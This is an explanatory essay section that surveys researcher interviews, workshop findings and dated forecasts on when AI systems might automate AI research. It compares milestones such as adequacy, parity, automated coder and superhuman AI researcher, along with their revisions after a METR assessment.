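The company is aiming for much more than this. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028. A system that could do this without people would take the field past adequacy. It could still benefit from human help, though, so OpenAI might have such a system for years before its human researchers added nothing.

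## Surveys and forecasts by researchers

OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a target the company set for itself. Other researchers have given their views in anonymous interviews or dated public forecasts. Few said when people would stop adding anything to progress, so comparing their answers with the removal test takes some care.

### What researchers told interviewers

Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities how far AI would automate their work within five years. Two expected agents to write code and run experiments from a plain-language description, which could automate half or more of their work. Two expected only a modest effect, and the other four expected something in between. One participant called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

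All eight thought AI would speed up research mainly by taking over engineering work such as writing and debugging code. Coming up with hypotheses and plans was just as important but seemed to take much less time, so it could become the bottleneck.

Six of the eight researchers doubted that AI would soon be able to carry out a well-defined experiment or fix a difficult bug alone. One said reliability mattered so much because, if an agent tests a new design and reports that it failed, the researcher can't tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake. The two optimists were more accurate, at least about Anthropic, where within two years Claude was running experiments towards goals set by people.

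In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report a larger set of interviews from August and September 2025. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other companies or nonprofits.

Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same path, in which AI gets good at coding, then works more independently, and finally makes discoveries itself. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could keep improving itself. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder for AI. Two participants thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle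 to tell good ones from bad.

These totals are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think, because Field and colleagues found many of the participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and people who find the subject silly were probably less likely to agree to take part. The differences between groups are more useful. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

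Each group had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another prove false. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises about AI, and one said colleagues might treat anyone who talked about an intelligence explosion as a crackpot. Participants also noted that believers tend to leave universities for AI companies, and that companies need to impress investors.

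Unlike most academics, company researchers had also seen unreleased models. METR's staff changed their minds after seeing Anthropic's internal data, so the company researchers' confidence probably came partly from better information. thezvi argued that this should have surprised nobody, since people with inside information had been saying for some time that it pointed to rapid progress.

### A company with 900 times the labour

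Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, thinking 30 times as fast. This would provide 900 times as much labour, while computing power for experiments would grow only at its usual rate.

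The table shows how many times as fast they thought AI would then progress, for different numbers of years' worth of ordinary progress.

| Researcher | 3–5 years of progress | 10 years | 30 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2–2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.3 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 3 | no estimate | no estimate | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–3.3 | no estimate |
| 5 | 3 | 5–10 | no estimate |

Most of the five researchers thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said experiments were already waiting for computing power. They disagreed about how much the copies could do to get around this. Estimates of how much faster experiments would go without bugs ranged from 5% to five times. One researcher thought setting better priorities between teams could make a project 10 to 100 times as fast, while another thought it would hardly matter.

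Suppose progress is proportional to labour raised to some power. If 900 times the labour doubles the speed of progress, the exponent is about 0.10, and if it makes progress 20 times as fast, the exponent is about 0.44. Greenblatt's rule of thumb uses an exponent of 0.55, which would make progress about 42 times as fast with the same increase in labour. The five researchers therefore expected a shortage of computing power to hold research back more than his rule implies, though he may not have intended the rule for such a large change.

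The scenario assumes that AI can do everything the staff could do, so the interviews aren't evidence that it will ever be able to. But they suggest that people would add little if it could. Bringing the original staff back would increase labour by one part in 900. Even with an exponent of 0.44, that would speed up progress by only about 0.05%.

### Why the same facts divide experts

The July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society for a day and a half. According to Toner and colleagues, participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid automation that would lead to AI far more capable than people. The other expected slower progress that would level off while people were still better at some important things.

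Both groups could explain away evidence against their view. Models at the time had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard, which suggested limited general intelligence. Someone who expected fast progress could reply that the models only lacked good software tools and would catch up quickly once they had them. Someone who expected slow progress could accept that AI was automating more and more tasks, but argue that these tasks were unusually easy to define and check, so rapid progress would only bring AI sooner to the tasks it couldn't do.

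People could add nothing even if progress stalled. In the workshop's "fizzle" scenario, AI automates more and more research, but each improvement is too small to lead to further ones, so capabilities level off.

Participants still thought some observations would help distinguish between their views, such as how quickly AI moved from engineering to running experiments, then to ideas and strategy. The workshop report warns that evidence about the hardest tasks may appear only shortly before full automation. In mid-2025 its authors knew of no benchmark for coming up with ideas, but TasteVal now covers part of that work.

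Other signs would come from how companies behave. If a company gave more of its computing power to experiments designed by AI, its managers would evidently trust AI's research taste. A company that laid off junior engineers while hiring more scientists would apparently expect to automate engineering first. Researchers could also count the improvements for which an AI would deserve first authorship. This count is closest to the removal test, but companies rarely publish such figures.

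### The milestone changes the date

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra warns that people who expect powerful AI within a few years can easily double or triple their forecast by changing how they define it. In early 2026, for example, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Her own forecast therefore ranged from about two years to about five, depending on the milestone.

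The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its *AI 2027* scenario, uses other milestones. Its "automated coder" arrives when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its "superhuman AI researcher" arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| Milestone | Forecaster and date | Forecast |
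|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: AI research continues without people at some pace | Cotra, early 2026 | Around 2028 |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Median of mid-2028 |
| Automated coder | Lifland, April 2026 | Median of mid-2030 |
| Parity: losing AI hurts more than losing people | Cotra, early 2026 | Around 2030 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo, August 2026 | 50% before 2029 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Probably in 2027 |
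| Full automation: research slows by about 5% at most without people | Greenblatt, early 2026 | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Supremacy: research speeds up without people | Cotra, early 2026 | Around 2031 |

The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone is much closer to parity than to supremacy, despite its name, because it compares AI alone with people alone. It is stricter than parity in one way, since the people are the best in the world. A company whose AI reached this milestone could still progress much more slowly if it fired its human researchers. The "automated coder" milestone is a similar comparison for programming only, so it doesn't cover whether AI can choose what to program.

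The estimates also depend heavily on how much AI helps today. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that coding uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. The time until the automated coder is then

d × log₂[(20 − 1)/(U − 1)],

where U is current uplift, d is the number of months in which U − 1 doubles, and 20 is the uplift at which Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, expects the milestone. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, his best guesses in August were an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. That gives 21 months, or about May 2028. With an uplift of 4, as Anthropic's staff had reported in April, the date would be September 2027. With 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered a rough lower bound, it would be spring 2030.

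### Revisions after METR's assessment

Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's November 5 report led some experts to expect automated research sooner. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They used METR's estimates of the overall acceleration and AI's share of it to calculate that AI had raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times its historical level. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

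All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that happened, people would probably add little or nothing to AI research.

The forecasters reached similar dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending Anthropic's index of automated tasks gave late 2027. Staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. When the forecasters kept only the simulations from their existing model that matched METR's estimates, the median was February 2027. The date was later when they also required the simulations to match a slower pace in May.

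The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them rely on METR's assessment or Anthropic's own figures. The filtered simulations were also among the model's most extreme, and they are the wrong ones to use if METR's estimate is too high.

thezvi quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. But a high score on the index wouldn't show that people had become useless. Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation would lead to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounded.

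The forecast also depends on nobody slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported, according to The Indian Express. If companies did slow down, the milestone could come after 2027 even if the forecasters were right about the technology.

### Reasons to expect people to stay

Timothy B. Lee doubts that AI will ever sustain itself without people, because industry depends on a lot of unwritten knowledge. His best examples come from chip factories, so he could be right about industry even if AI agents did all the research. Some participants in the Georgetown workshop similarly thought that an AI that was excellent at AI research might still need costly new data before it could do much in other fields.

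The engineer Eric Drexler describes AI self-improvement as a process shared among people and many AI systems, and disagrees with the usual picture of one AI that rewrites itself. His account is a good description of how AI companies operate now, with some agents writing code, other systems reviewing or monitoring it, and people setting goals. But it doesn't show that the process will always need people. If AI took over the human tasks one at a time, the process would still involve many systems but no people.

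In one of three possible futures that Anthropic described in *When AI builds itself*, people continue to set the direction of research. They would still add to progress if they chose better directions than AI would, but might not if the company only wanted to keep people in charge. A professor in China told Field and colleagues that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means".

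Some academics in those interviews had a more direct reason to think that people would remain necessary. A doctoral student argued that language models could brainstorm but not produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such an idea beforehand. Claude's 3SUM algorithm has since weakened the claim that models can't produce such ideas, at least for mathematics, and the difficulty of recognising them beforehand applies to people too. The student said an AI would make a real contribution if it proposed a new way to refine trained models and showed that the method worked at a large scale.

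### Which forecasts were too low?

Forecasters have had trouble estimating even the current year's speed of research. Greenblatt expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, well below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates. Anthropic came closer to that figure in late September, when its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, as thezvi notes.

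Greenblatt had also been cautious about full automation. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he wrote that reaching it before 2028 would probably take a breakthrough well above the existing trend. By early 2026 he had nearly doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, from about 15%, partly because agents had become so good at large, easily checked tasks (Redwood Research). He gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 only about a 6% chance (Redwood Research), and that forecast can't be scored yet.

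The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, initially predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July. Second Thoughts pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, and that AI's effect on the pace of research, by the forecasters' own estimate, had reached only 17% of what they had predicted. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that this effect was five months ahead of the scenario. Either it grew extremely quickly during 2026, or at least one of these estimates was badly wrong.

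AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In December 2025 the project pushed them back by about three years, and Kokotajlo said things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The August dates were slightly earlier again, and the November dates were much earlier. Three moves in the same direction may mean that the forecasters were reacting too slowly to new evidence, but three moves would also all go the same way by chance about one time in four.

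Whether the forecasts for 2026 were too low depends on METR's very uncertain estimate. At the low end of METR's range, if AI still caused 80% of the acceleration, AI would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, and Greenblatt's forecast would have been right.
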